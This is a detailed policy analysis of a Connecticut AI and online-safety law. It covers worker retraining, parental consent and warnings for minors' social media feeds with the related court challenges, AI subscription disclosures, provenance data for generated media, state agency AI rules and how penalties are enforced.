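A claims processor laid off by the Hartford insurer would receive the notice about the academy after applying for unemployment benefits, and she could then take a short online course and earn a badge. The course may help her if another office wants someone who can do similar work with AI. If insurers across the state are cutting the same job, she may need to learn a different occupation, which usually takes much longer, and section 17 provides no income while she studies.

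Older retraining programs have had mixed results. In randomized trials, some programs that prepared people for particular jobs with local employers raised participants' earnings considerably. These programs typically screened applicants, lasted for weeks or months and helped people find work. More general training has often had smaller effects. A short online course on AI would have little in common with the successful programs unless the academy tied it to actual vacancies. The academy could do this through the industry partners and workforce boards it must work with, but section 17 does not require it to link training to particular jobs.

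Completion rates and later employment alone would not show that a course worked. People who finish an online course are probably more motivated than those who don't, and might have found jobs anyway. Comparing people who claimed benefits just before and just after the notices began would avoid this problem, but the effect would probably be too small to detect. If 2% of claimants took a course and it raised their chance of finding work by 10 percentage points, employment among all claimants would rise by only 0.2 points. The academy could learn more by assigning places in a popular course by lottery and comparing the winners' later wages with the losers'.

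A New York bill would have employers bear more of the cost. According to National Law Review, the "automation displacement protection act" would apply to employers with at least 50 full-time workers in the state. Workers who lost their jobs to automation would get a 90-day transition period, with continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining program. Employers that willfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Such a law would help workers more directly than a notice about online courses. It would also give employers a strong reason to deny that automation caused a layoff, so the state would need a better way to verify the cause than a checkbox on a form.

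## How are minors' social media feeds restricted, and will courts allow it?

Section 39 of the Act contains the default limits, a mental health warning and the rule on parental consent for minors' personalized feeds. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, and its text closely follows the governor's House Bill 5037. Other states have passed similar rules, and the technology industry has challenged many of them in court, with mixed results.

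### Which feeds need a parent's consent

The section covers any website or app that recommends or ranks text, images or video posted by its users, if doing so is a significant part of its service. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube clearly qualify, but Netflix does not because its users don't supply the shows. The Connecticut General Assembly set no minimum number of users, so a small discussion forum could qualify. Sites that mainly sell goods are exempt, as are tools that schools use under certain contracts.

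The rule applies when a platform selects posts using, even in part, information associated with a user or the user's device. The platform must first use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods to determine that the user is an adult, or get verifiable consent from a minor's parent. Some kinds of selection need neither step:

- posts from accounts the user subscribes to, or particular posts the user has asked to see or block
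- search results and private messages
- the next item in a series by the same author
- selection based on privacy or accessibility settings, or on technical facts about the device
- selection based on information that is not persistently tied to the user and does not concern what the user viewed before

A 14-year-old whose parents refuse consent can therefore still use TikTok. She could watch videos from accounts she follows, or a list of popular videos that is the same for every user. The platform generally may not charge her more or remove other features because of the rule.

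The Act lets each platform choose how to check ages. A platform could ask for an identity document, estimate age from a face, or use the age of the account, since an account opened before 2010 almost certainly belongs to an adult by 2028. The platform must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep it. If reasonable methods leave a user's age unclear, the platform must presume for the feed rule that the user is an adult until it actually knows otherwise.

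### The default settings for minors

A minor whose parent has consented still starts with these settings:

- at most one hour a day of personalized feeds
- no notifications about personalized recommendations between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time
- no viewing of the minor's posts, and no replies or messages, by people the minor is not connected to
- no "sensitive content"

A parent can choose different hours for notifications and a different daily limit. Oddly, the provision on contact lets a parent require the restricted mode, which is already the default, but contains nothing about turning it off.

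The daily hour applies to each platform separately, so a teenager with three apps could watch three hours of personalized video. "Sensitive content" means only what the platform considers a violation of its own community standards. Platforms already try to remove most of that for everyone, so this setting may change little.

Each platform must also publish yearly figures on how many users it had, how many had a parent's consent and how many had the default settings on. It must also report average daily use by age and hour of day. The first figures are due by March 1, 2028 and cover 2027, before the section takes effect. They will show little about consent, but the daily use figures could be a baseline for judging whether the law changes anything.

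### A warning that adults will see too

The required warning cites the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesperson. It states that social media may benefit some young users but is linked to "significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe".

When a user first opens a platform each day, the warning must fill at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the user cannot dismiss it. After three hours of use that day, and after every further hour, it must fill at least 25% of the screen for ten seconds unless the user closes it.

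A platform may skip the warning only for users it "has reasonably determined" are not minors. The presumption that a user of unknown age is an adult applies only to the subsection on feeds, so adults who have not shown their age will get the warning. This result may be unintended. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an analysis of House Bill 5037, summarized the warning as one for minors and described the presumption as applying to the whole bill.

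The presumption doesn't cover the default settings either. Those settings protect every user under 18, and the Act does not limit them to users the platform knows are minors. A platform that cannot tell a user is 15 could therefore comply with the feed rule and still break the one-hour limit. A court might require some knowledge of the user's age before finding a violation, but a cautious platform may give the minors' settings to everyone whose age is unclear.

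### One day on one app

Suppose a 14-year-old in Bridgeport has registered with her real age. Her mother has consented to a personalized feed and kept the default settings. On a school day in February 2028, the girl opens a video app at 7:15 a.m. and sees the large warning for 30 seconds. She watches recommended videos for 20 minutes, then for another 40 minutes starting at 3:30 p.m.

At 4:10 her hour is over and the app must stop showing her the personalized feed. She stays on the app, watching accounts she follows and messaging friends. At 6:10 she reaches three hours of total use and gets the smaller warning, which she closes. From 9 p.m. the app must not notify her about recommended videos, but the limit covers only those notifications, so her phone can still buzz at 11 p.m. when a friend messages her.

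Her 45-year-old neighbor uses the same app and has declined to upload a driver's license. The app's estimate of his age is inconclusive. He gets a personalized feed without needing anyone's consent, and the Act does not limit him to an hour. But he sees the same 30-second warning every morning, which adds up to about three hours a year for each platform he opens daily. He can avoid the warning by proving his age. If the app gives minors' settings to everyone whose age it is unsure of, he will also have to prove his age to keep his feed after the first hour.

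### The cases in other states

There is no widely reported lawsuit against section 39. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, YouTube, Snap and Reddit, has brought most of the cases against similar laws, and the list of lawsuits on its website includes none against Connecticut. That is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out the group's suit against Vermont. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced one of the group's latest suits, filed only seven weeks before New York's law was due to start, so NetChoice may be waiting to sue Connecticut.

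| State | What the law requires | Status in December 2026 | Matching part of section 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Health information for minors | Blocked; state dropped its appeal | Warning |
| Minnesota | Warning for every user at every visit | In effect since July; no reported ruling on the challenge | Warning |
| New York | Repeated mental health warnings | Due to start in January 2027; suit filed in November | Warning |
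| California | Parent's consent for personalized feeds, with a one-hour default | Judge refused in August to block it | Feed rule and time limit |
| Virginia | Daily time limit on social media | Blocked in February | Time limit |
| Ohio | Parent's consent for accounts of children under 16 | Appeals court ruled for the state in June | Consent |
| Florida | Limits on children's accounts | Appeals court allowed enforcement in October | Consent and age checks |
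| Nebraska | Age checks and parent's consent | Blocked in June | Consent and age checks |

Most of these rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. A judge who grants one has found that the challenger will probably win, but has not finally decided the case.

### Can a state make platforms show a warning?

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make people deliver its messages. A law that compels speech usually has to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. Courts apply a much easier test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, when a business must disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech. The choice of test will probably decide whether Connecticut's warning survives.

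Colorado argued that the easier test should apply to its law, but a federal judge disagreed. The law required larger platforms to give minors research-based information about how social media affects their brains and health. Companies could write the message themselves, and one option was to show it in a pop-up after an hour of use or late at night. Martínez (2025), in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, held that such messages are not commercial speech because they are not advertisements, do not refer to a particular product, and are not something the companies have an economic reason to provide.

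The last of these reasons is too broad. Cigarette makers have no economic reason to print cancer warnings either, yet courts have generally treated those warnings as commercial disclosures. Martínez's better argument was that platforms would have to give an opinion on a scientifically and politically disputed matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups agreed on appeal that the message would be "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

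Colorado replied that its law was part of a long tradition of ensuring that consumers get accurate information, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support. But Colorado dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had filed a brief against the law. The injunction therefore stands, and no appeals court has ruled on Martínez's reasoning.

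Connecticut's warning is easier to defend than Colorado's in one respect. The Surgeon General did warn about social media and young people in 2023, so a sentence reporting that warning is literally true. That may not be enough, because the same year a federal appeals court in California rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, including a version that attributed the claim to the international agency that made it.

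The warning's size is also a problem. In 2019 the same court blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not justified taking up so much space. Connecticut's first warning covers 75% of the screen, stops people from reading anything for half a minute, and reaches adults who have not proved their age. A judge could easily think of less restrictive options, such as a smaller warning shown only to known minors, or the state's own advertising campaign.

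New York's case matters most for Connecticut because both states are in the Second Circuit, along with Vermont, and that appeals court's decisions bind Connecticut's federal trial judges. NetChoice relies on the Colorado ruling in its New York suit, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. It wants an injunction before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NetChoice Challenges New York's Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start* (2026). In 2009 the Second Circuit let New York City require chain restaurants to post calorie counts, but the harm from social media is much more disputed than the number of calories in a meal, which anyone can measure.

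Minnesota's law goes further than Connecticut's because it requires a warning for every user at every visit, according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A judge let the law take effect on July 1, but MPR News (2026) found no warnings on several sites that morning, and the state's attorney general was not yet enforcing it. In August, the attorney general argued that the law posed "little risk" of chilling speech, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). California also faces a First Amendment suit over a Surgeon General warning, Bilyk reported in October in *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (2026).

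The warning is probably the part of section 39 that courts are most likely to strike down, at least at its present size and as applied to adults. The legislature could still shrink the warning in 2027, before it takes effect.

### Is a personalized feed the platform's own speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order. It did not decide whether a feed is also protected when its algorithm responds only to how users behave. If a program shows a girl more skateboarding because she watched skateboarding, it is hard to identify a message the company wants to send. Feeds usually combine both kinds of ranking, since the same program may also demote posts that the company considers hateful or false.

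California's Senate Bill 976 is the closest match to Connecticut's feed rule. It also requires a parent's consent for personalized feeds and limits them to an hour a day by default. In December 2024 Judge Edward Davila ruled that feeds built from users' actions are not protected editorial content, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. An appeals court let most of the law take effect in September 2025, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) announced.

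TikTok, Meta and YouTube then sought their own injunctions. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on August 5, Davila (2026) refused to block the provisions they challenged, including the feed rule and the one-hour default. This is the most favorable ruling for Connecticut in any of the cases, although it came from a trial judge in another circuit and is not a final decision.

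Virginia fared worse in court. A federal judge blocked its daily time limit on February 27, relying partly on *Moody*, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). But Virginia limited minors' access to the platforms, while Connecticut limits only the personalized feed. After an hour, a teenager in Connecticut can still read, post, search and watch the accounts she follows. A platform can also still express its editorial preferences by choosing a front page for all minors. Connecticut can therefore argue that it regulates how companies use personal data and leaves minors free to see any particular post.

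Two smaller parts of section 39 look weaker. Davila's 2024 ruling blocked California's limits on the hours when platforms could send minors notifications. Connecticut's limit is narrower, covering only notifications about personalized recommendations, but a company would surely cite the ruling. Davila also blocked a requirement that platforms publish how many minors use them, because he saw no reason why publishing the number would reduce minors' use, according to Missoula Current. The same objection applies to Connecticut's yearly figures, although data on consent and daily use would help the state check whether its rules work. Davila left California's private mode for minors in place, which supports Connecticut's rule on contact with strangers.

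### Age checks and parents' consent

A platform must distinguish minors from adults before it can treat them differently, and adults who want to stay anonymous may object to proving their age. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. That ruling does not settle the question for feeds, because minors have a constitutional right to see most of what appears on social media but not pornography.

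Lower courts are divided. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules as likely violating the rights of users and companies, but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, ruled for Ohio. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *Netchoice stories*, criticized the court for relying on "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignoring contrary evidence. The Eleventh Circuit then let Florida enforce its restrictions, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

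The Ohio decision also weakens the Colorado one, because Martínez had twice cited the trial court's ruling against Ohio, including its comparison of social media companies to newspaper publishers.

Connecticut's age checks are milder than many, which should help the state in court. Nobody has to prove their age to open an account, and an adult whose age stays unclear can keep a personalized feed. But the warning weakens this defense by giving adults a daily reason to hand over identification. The age checks would be easier to defend if a court struck down the warning alone.

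### The Section 230 argument

Platforms could also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post and overrides conflicting state laws. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Facebook kept this protection even when its algorithms recommended users' posts. A platform could argue that Connecticut would punish it for making the same kind of recommendations.

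The state can reply that the feed rule does not make a company responsible for what users post. A company violates the rule by using a minor's data without consent, even if every recommended video is harmless. This reply is weaker for the rule on "sensitive content", because a platform breaks that rule by letting a minor see particular posts. Section 230 gives platforms little defense against the warning requirement, because the warning is not a user's post.

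### How strong is the evidence of harm?

California's attorney general, supporting Colorado, argued that excessive social media use makes young people more susceptible to depression, anxiety, self-harm and suicide, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). In the Minnesota case, NetChoice called the subject one of "intense scholarly and social debate", as MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) reported. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay states $17 billion over harm to teenagers, but the settlement ended a trial early, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states* (2026), so it did not resolve the scientific question.

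The two sides often cite different kinds of numbers. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited research linking more than three hours of daily social media use to about twice the risk of poor mental health in adolescents. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski studied more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Neither result shows what causes what, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

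Better causal evidence comes mostly from adults. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) found that paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

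These effects are small for an average person but could matter across a population. Suppose 10% of teenagers have symptoms above the threshold for depression, and symptoms follow a bell curve. If social media worsened everyone's symptoms by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the threshold would rise to about 11.6%, or about 1,600 more teenagers in every 100,000.

Section 39 changes whether data about a teenager determine what she sees, and none of these studies tested that. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, came closer by switching consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds. Those adults spent much less time on the platforms, which suggests that personalization keeps people scrolling, but the study did not measure teenagers' mental health.

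The size of the effects also matters in court. In its 2011 decision on violent video games, the Supreme Court dismissed the evidence of harm because most of it showed only correlation and the effects were small. Connecticut's warning would face the same objection under strict scrutiny. If judges treat the feed rule as a limit on the use of data, they will probably accept less certain evidence.

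## What are the rules for AI subscriptions, generated media and state agencies?

The rules on AI subscriptions and generated media, and most of those on state agencies, took effect on October 1, 2026, while the limits on minors' feeds start in 2028. The subscription rule was originally section 1 of Public Act 26-15. Public Act 26-100, which also replaced the verification pilot, repealed that section and replaced it with section 46, which covers far fewer companies.

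### A subscription rule that shrank before it started

Section 1 would have applied to anyone who sold Connecticut residents a subscription to a product that used any form of AI. Because the Act's definition of AI covers film recommenders, Netflix would have had to comply. Section 46 applies only to a company that produces a generative AI system with more than one million users a month, makes it available to the public for personal use, and sells it by subscription. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar", which is true of the notice they require but not of the companies they cover.

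Senator Maroney probably narrowed his own rule. He and Representative Lemar offered Connecticut General Assembly's *Amendment LCO No. 6092* (2026), the strike-all amendment to the second bill. Some lawyers missed the change, and Morrison Foerster still described the broader rule in a summary dated June 8, six days after Lamont signed the repeal. Section 1 never had a user threshold, so any threshold that a summary gives for subscriptions comes either from section 46 or, by mistake, from section 15, which covers generated media and uses the same figure.

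The new rule also protects fewer customers. It covers Connecticut residents who use the service personally, but not people who use it for work or on behalf of an organization, according to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026).

It is less clear whether a text-only chatbot counts. The law defines a generative AI system as technology that generates "images, audio or video", including any system that uses deep learning or natural language processing. The notice must list limits on tokens and transcription, which suggests that legislators had text products in mind too. The question may rarely matter, since most big chatbots can also make pictures or speak their answers.

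### What the notice must contain

Before charging a new customer, the company must give written notice of the key terms and get the customer's written acceptance. The notice must contain enough information for a reasonable person to decide whether to buy. It must state any limits the company may impose, including those in response to the customer's actions, and whether the company has discretion to cut off a feature or reduce its quantity or quality.

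A renewal notice has to cover only new or changed limits and powers. If nothing has changed, the customer's original acceptance is probably enough, though the text could be read to require a new one each time. If something has changed, the company cannot renew the plan until the customer accepts, so a customer who ignores the notice may lose the service.

The rule places obligations on companies that change limits after customers sign up, as PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) described, but only at renewal. A company that sells a yearly plan could cut its limits in the second month and wait another ten months to send a notice, provided it had disclosed at the start that it might cut them.

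Anthropic's Max plan is an example of what a notice would have to cover. In July 2025 the plan's usage limits reset every five hours, and Anthropic was adding two weekly limits, one for all use and one for its most advanced model. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* reports that a lawsuit alleges the real limits fell short of what Anthropic had marketed and that customers could hardly tell what they were. A customer named Kahn had upgraded to the "20x" tier for heavy coding work, and one five-hour session used 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate the allowance would last fewer than seven sessions, or about 33 of the 168 hours in a week.

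If those limits still applied, a notice under section 46 would have to disclose all three, along with any power Anthropic kept to tighten them. The label "20x" would probably not be enough, because it only compares the plan with a cheaper one. Anthropic could reasonably object that it cannot promise a number of messages, since a long coding task uses far more computing power than a short question. It could state the limits in tokens, but few buyers know how many tokens they use, so typical examples might help them more. Kahn might not get a notice if he were coding for a job.

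### Does AI need its own subscription law?

Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), called Connecticut's the first AI-specific subscription law they had seen. The state already had a general law on automatic renewals, which since July 2026 has required businesses to send a yearly reminder and offer an easy way to cancel, according to Greenwich Free Press. Subscription Insider noted that lawmakers could write different requirements for each kind of product, which would inconvenience companies that sell several.

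One argument for the rule is that AI plans are harder for buyers to understand than most subscriptions, such as gym memberships, because they combine fees with token allowances and tiers of models that can change within weeks. Connecticut House Democrats' *The C.A.R.T. Act* defends the rule as a way to help people understand limits and changes before they pay or renew.

A more serious weakness is that a company can comply by reserving the right to make any change it wants. A notice such as "We may change or reduce any feature at any time" is accurate but helps the customer very little. The rule sets no minimum quality of service and gives customers no refund if their plan gets worse. It should help more with numerical limits, which customers can compare between companies.

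### Which generated media must carry a record

Section 15 requires the makers of publicly available image, audio and video generators with more than one million users a month to attach provenance data, which show where a file came from. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* linked the rule to concerns about deepfakes, misinformation and fraud.

The data must let a consumer assess whether the company's own system made or materially altered the file, so a mark that only the company could read would not comply. Minor edits such as brightening, cropping or removing background noise do not count as material, but swapping one face for another surely does. The company does not have to identify the user or reveal trade secrets. The section exempts sales to other businesses, services that only provide video games or interactive experiences, and tools used solely to upscale, compress or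 clean up a file.

Companies must attach the data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". They must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to tamper with or remove. The section gives one example, the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google.

### How signed records and watermarks work

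C2PA works like a tamper-evident label. When a generator makes a picture, its software records which tool made it and that the tool used AI. It then computes a hash of the picture, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds the hash to the record. The company then signs the record with a secret digital key.

Any software can check the signature with the matching public key. Editing the picture changes its hash, so it no longer matches the one in the record, and rewriting the record makes the signature invalid. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record while keeping the earlier one, so a file can carry its whole history.

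The signature makes a record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the file. Most C2PA data sit in the file's metadata, which a website may discard when it resizes an upload. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Section 15 names C2PA as a way to make data difficult to remove, although easy removal is the main weakness of signed metadata. A company that used only C2PA could still cite the statute and argue that it had complied.

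A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes pixels to form an invisible pattern that a detector can read. Such marks often survive screenshots and compression, but detection is probabilistic.

Suppose a watermark contains 64 bits, and the detector reports a watermark when at least 50 match. Compression could then corrupt up to 14 bits without preventing detection. In a picture with no watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching by accident, so the chance that 50 or more match is about 3.5 in a million. A platform that scanned 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 350. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer pictures but miss more damaged watermarks.

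Determined people can remove watermarks too. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked pictures and used another model to reconstruct them. This destroyed many of the marks but left the pictures looking much the same. Watermarks and signed records work better together, because a watermark can carry an identification number that lets a checker find a stored copy of the signed record after a website has deleted the original.

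### What happens when people post the files

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, containing C2PA data, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that it was not real, in a notice in the video's description. That month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labeled about 30% of its 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos.

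Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms may have improved since. They still point to a large gap in section 15, which places no duty on the sites where people see the files. The Act instead requires a working group to propose legislation that would make social media platforms signal when they display synthetic content.

California has already gone further than Connecticut. It passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved the law's start date to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms.

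| | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for generators | More than one million users a month | More than one million users a month |
| Hidden data in images, audio and video | Yes, where reasonable | Yes, where feasible and reasonable |
| Free tool for checking files | No | Yes |
| Option for users to add a visible label | No | Yes |
| Large platforms must show provenance data | No | From January 2027 |

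A company that complies with California's law will probably meet Connecticut's requirements with little extra work. Connecticut residents may also benefit from California's platform rules if companies find it easier to show the data to everyone.

### Would the data stop a deepfake?

A fraudster is unlikely to use a tool that labels its output when other tools do not. Some image models are free to download, and a user can delete the code that adds the label. Section 15 also excludes text, so it does not cover a fake news article.

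People may also wrongly trust any picture without a label. Suppose 20% of the pictures on a site are AI-generated, 30% of those keep a readable label, and no real photograph is labeled by mistake. Of every 100 pictures, 14 are then unlabeled AI pictures and 80 are real. A picture with no label still has about a 15% chance of being AI-generated, only slightly below the 20% chance for any picture on the site.

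Even so, much misleading material comes from people who use popular apps and don't try to hide it. A record helps a newspaper or court trace such a file, and it costs the company very little. That seems reason enough for the rule, though it will help only modestly with checking files and do little against organized fraud.

WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) warned that the October start gave companies a "compressed compliance runway". Companies had about four months to prepare. The short deadline is less of a problem for the provenance rule than for the subscription rule, because several large companies already attached C2PA data and California had passed its law two years earlier. The state has not publicized either rule much. In September, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws*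 (2026) listed the Act's new duties on chatbots and employment but did not mention subscriptions or generated media.

### What state agencies must publish

The 2023 law on state agencies' use of AI already required a public inventory and an assessment before an agency started using an AI system. In early 2024, the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning office, adopted a policy on responsible use. Sections 37 and 38 require agencies to publish more.

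The inventory already recorded each system's name, vendor and uses, whether it made or informed decisions, and whether the agency had assessed it beforehand. Connecticut General Assembly members added three items in section 37:

- the date of the last impact assessment
- whether the system has access to information that identifies people in the state
- its known risks to individuals, communities and state employees

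The first inventory with these items is due on the state's open data portal by December 31, 2026. Of the three items, the date may be the most useful, because it will show which systems have changed for years without a new assessment. But agencies must supply the information only "to the extent practicable based on available data", so an agency that has never looked for risks can truthfully report that it knows of none.

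Section 38 requires state agencies to follow standards from the Office of Policy and Management and the Department of Administrative Services whenever they buy AI, use it to deliver public benefits, or use it in work that materially affects people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare. An agency that buys an AI system must complete an impact assessment and post it on its website at least 60 days before deploying the system.

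Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them.

Suppose Connecticut's Department of Social Services buys software to flag food assistance applications that may be fraudulent, and wants to start using it on April 1, 2027. It must post its assessment of the software by January 31. A legal aid lawyer could read the assessment, notice that nobody had tested the software on applicants with irregular wages, and complain before it affected anyone. The department would not have to answer her or delay the launch. If the software flagged an application and the department denied it, the applicant could appeal under existing benefits law, but section 38 gives her no right to know that software was involved.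 Starting in October 2027, a private employer that used similar software to rank her would have to tell her so.

The department might also argue that section 38 does not apply, because the definition excludes cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems in which AI is "incidental and not determinative". If the quoted words apply only to systems, every data analytics tool is exempt. That arguably includes a program that scores applications for fraud. A court should prefer the narrower reading, in which the quoted words also limit the exemption for tools, since the broader one would exempt much of the software the section seems meant to control.

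### Who decides what is safe enough?

The main criticism of section 38 is that it sets almost no standards itself. Two executive branch offices write the rules for other executive agencies. The section doesn't require those offices to consult the public, and it sets no penalty for agencies that ignore the rules. One governor could make the rules strict, and a later one could relax them without a vote in the legislature.

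Its defenders can fairly reply that officials can revise a policy much faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that publication puts some pressure on agencies. The 60-day wait may frustrate an agency with an urgent need, but cybersecurity tools, where a delay could do the most harm, are probably exempt. Requiring the two offices to publish their standards for comment would have addressed much of the criticism with little added burden.

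### Opening the state's data

Section 36 takes effect on July 1, 2027. By January 1, 2028, the state's chief data officer must review the data that executive agencies hold and publish whatever could be useful for AI and other statistical work. The aim is to create economic opportunity. For example, a company might use years of traffic records to predict where crashes will happen.

The obvious worry is privacy, because removing names often does not make data anonymous. Suppose a file gives the sex and date of birth of each person in a town of 20,000. Over 80 years there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, or 58,400 combinations with sex. If people were spread evenly across them, a given person would have about a 71% chance (e^(−20,000/58,400)) of being the only one in town with their combination. Anyone who knew a neighbor's sex and date of birth could probably find that neighbor's record.

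Section 36 requires officials to work out what they must combine or redact before they publish. Giving only the year of birth would leave 160 combinations, with about 125 people in each. That protects people well in this example, but each extra detail, such as an occupation or a diagnosis, divides the groups further. Officials cannot recall a file once companies have copied it or trained a model on it, so a mistake here would be harder to correct than a bad entry in the inventory.

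## Who enforces the law, what does it cost, and what is in force?

The attorney general enforces most of the Act's duties on private companies, mainly through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act. For most of those duties, he is the only enforcer. The whistleblower section has its own penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. People who think hiring software discriminated against them can still complain to the state's human rights commission.

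### From an investigation to a court order

CUTPA divides enforcement between the commissioner of consumer protection and the attorney general. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a Unfair Trade Practices* (2026), the commissioner can subpoena witnesses and documents, enter business premises and serve an "investigative demand", which requires a company to report the relevant facts in writing. The commissioner can then hold a hearing, order the company to stop, fine it and order refunds. The attorney general takes cases to the Superior Court, where a judge can issue an injunction and order the company to return money it gained unlawfully.

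Since October 1, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Recommendations from the Department of Consumer Protection* (2026) has let the commissioner order refunds in cases involving less than $25,000 per consumer. The old limit was $10,000 and was not stated per consumer.

Most of the Act's rules cannot be enforced this way, because they "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General". It is less clear whether the commissioner may still investigate and pass the results to the attorney general. CUTPA's provisions on subpoenas and investigative demands name only the commissioner, so a company could object to their use here. The state could reply that gathering facts is not enforcement. The two offices have also long worked together, and complaints in ordinary CUTPA cases often describe the attorney general as acting at the commissioner's request.

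Many cases will probably end in a settlement. CUTPA allows an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to change its conduct and may pay a settlement, refunds and the state's investigative costs. The company does not admit that it broke the law, but it can owe penalties if it breaks its promise.

### What a violation can cost

Secondary sources differ on the penalties. The Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026), the legislature's official cost estimate, mentions penalties of $1,000 to $25,000, while Inside Privacy reports penalties of up to $5,000 per willful violation.

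Under *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 42-110o*, a court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation of CUTPA. The $25,000 maximum applies when a company violates an injunction or a temporary restraining order, according to Counsel Stack's *Connecticut § 42-110o* (2026). A company that has never been to court over its conduct therefore faces the $5,000 maximum.

"Willful" violations include cases in which the company "should have known" that its conduct was a violation, and a large AI company could hardly claim to be unaware of the Act. The state does not need to prove willfulness to get an injunction or refunds.

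The total depends mostly on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company with several million users worldwide sells an image generator for $20 a month. It signs up 30,000 Connecticut residents and charges them for three months without getting their written acceptance of the terms. The possible costs are:

- $5,000, if the whole sign-up process counts as one violation
- $150 million, if each customer counts as one (30,000 × $5,000)
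- $1.8 million in refunds (30,000 × $60), or less if the judge allows for the use customers got from the product
- $5 million more, if the company charges another 200 people after a court has ordered it to stop (200 × $25,000)

Neither the Act nor CUTPA's penalty section specifies how to count violations. The subscription rule forbids charging "a consumer" without acceptance, which supports counting each customer as a separate violation. But $5,000 is the maximum per violation, so a judge who thought $150 million excessive could set $50 per customer, for a total of $1.5 million. The count is also unclear for companion chatbots, where a missing hourly notice could be one violation per user, per conversation or per hour.

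### Are the penalties too small to matter?

If a court counts a company's whole practice as one violation, a $5,000 fine would be too small to make any large company redesign a product.

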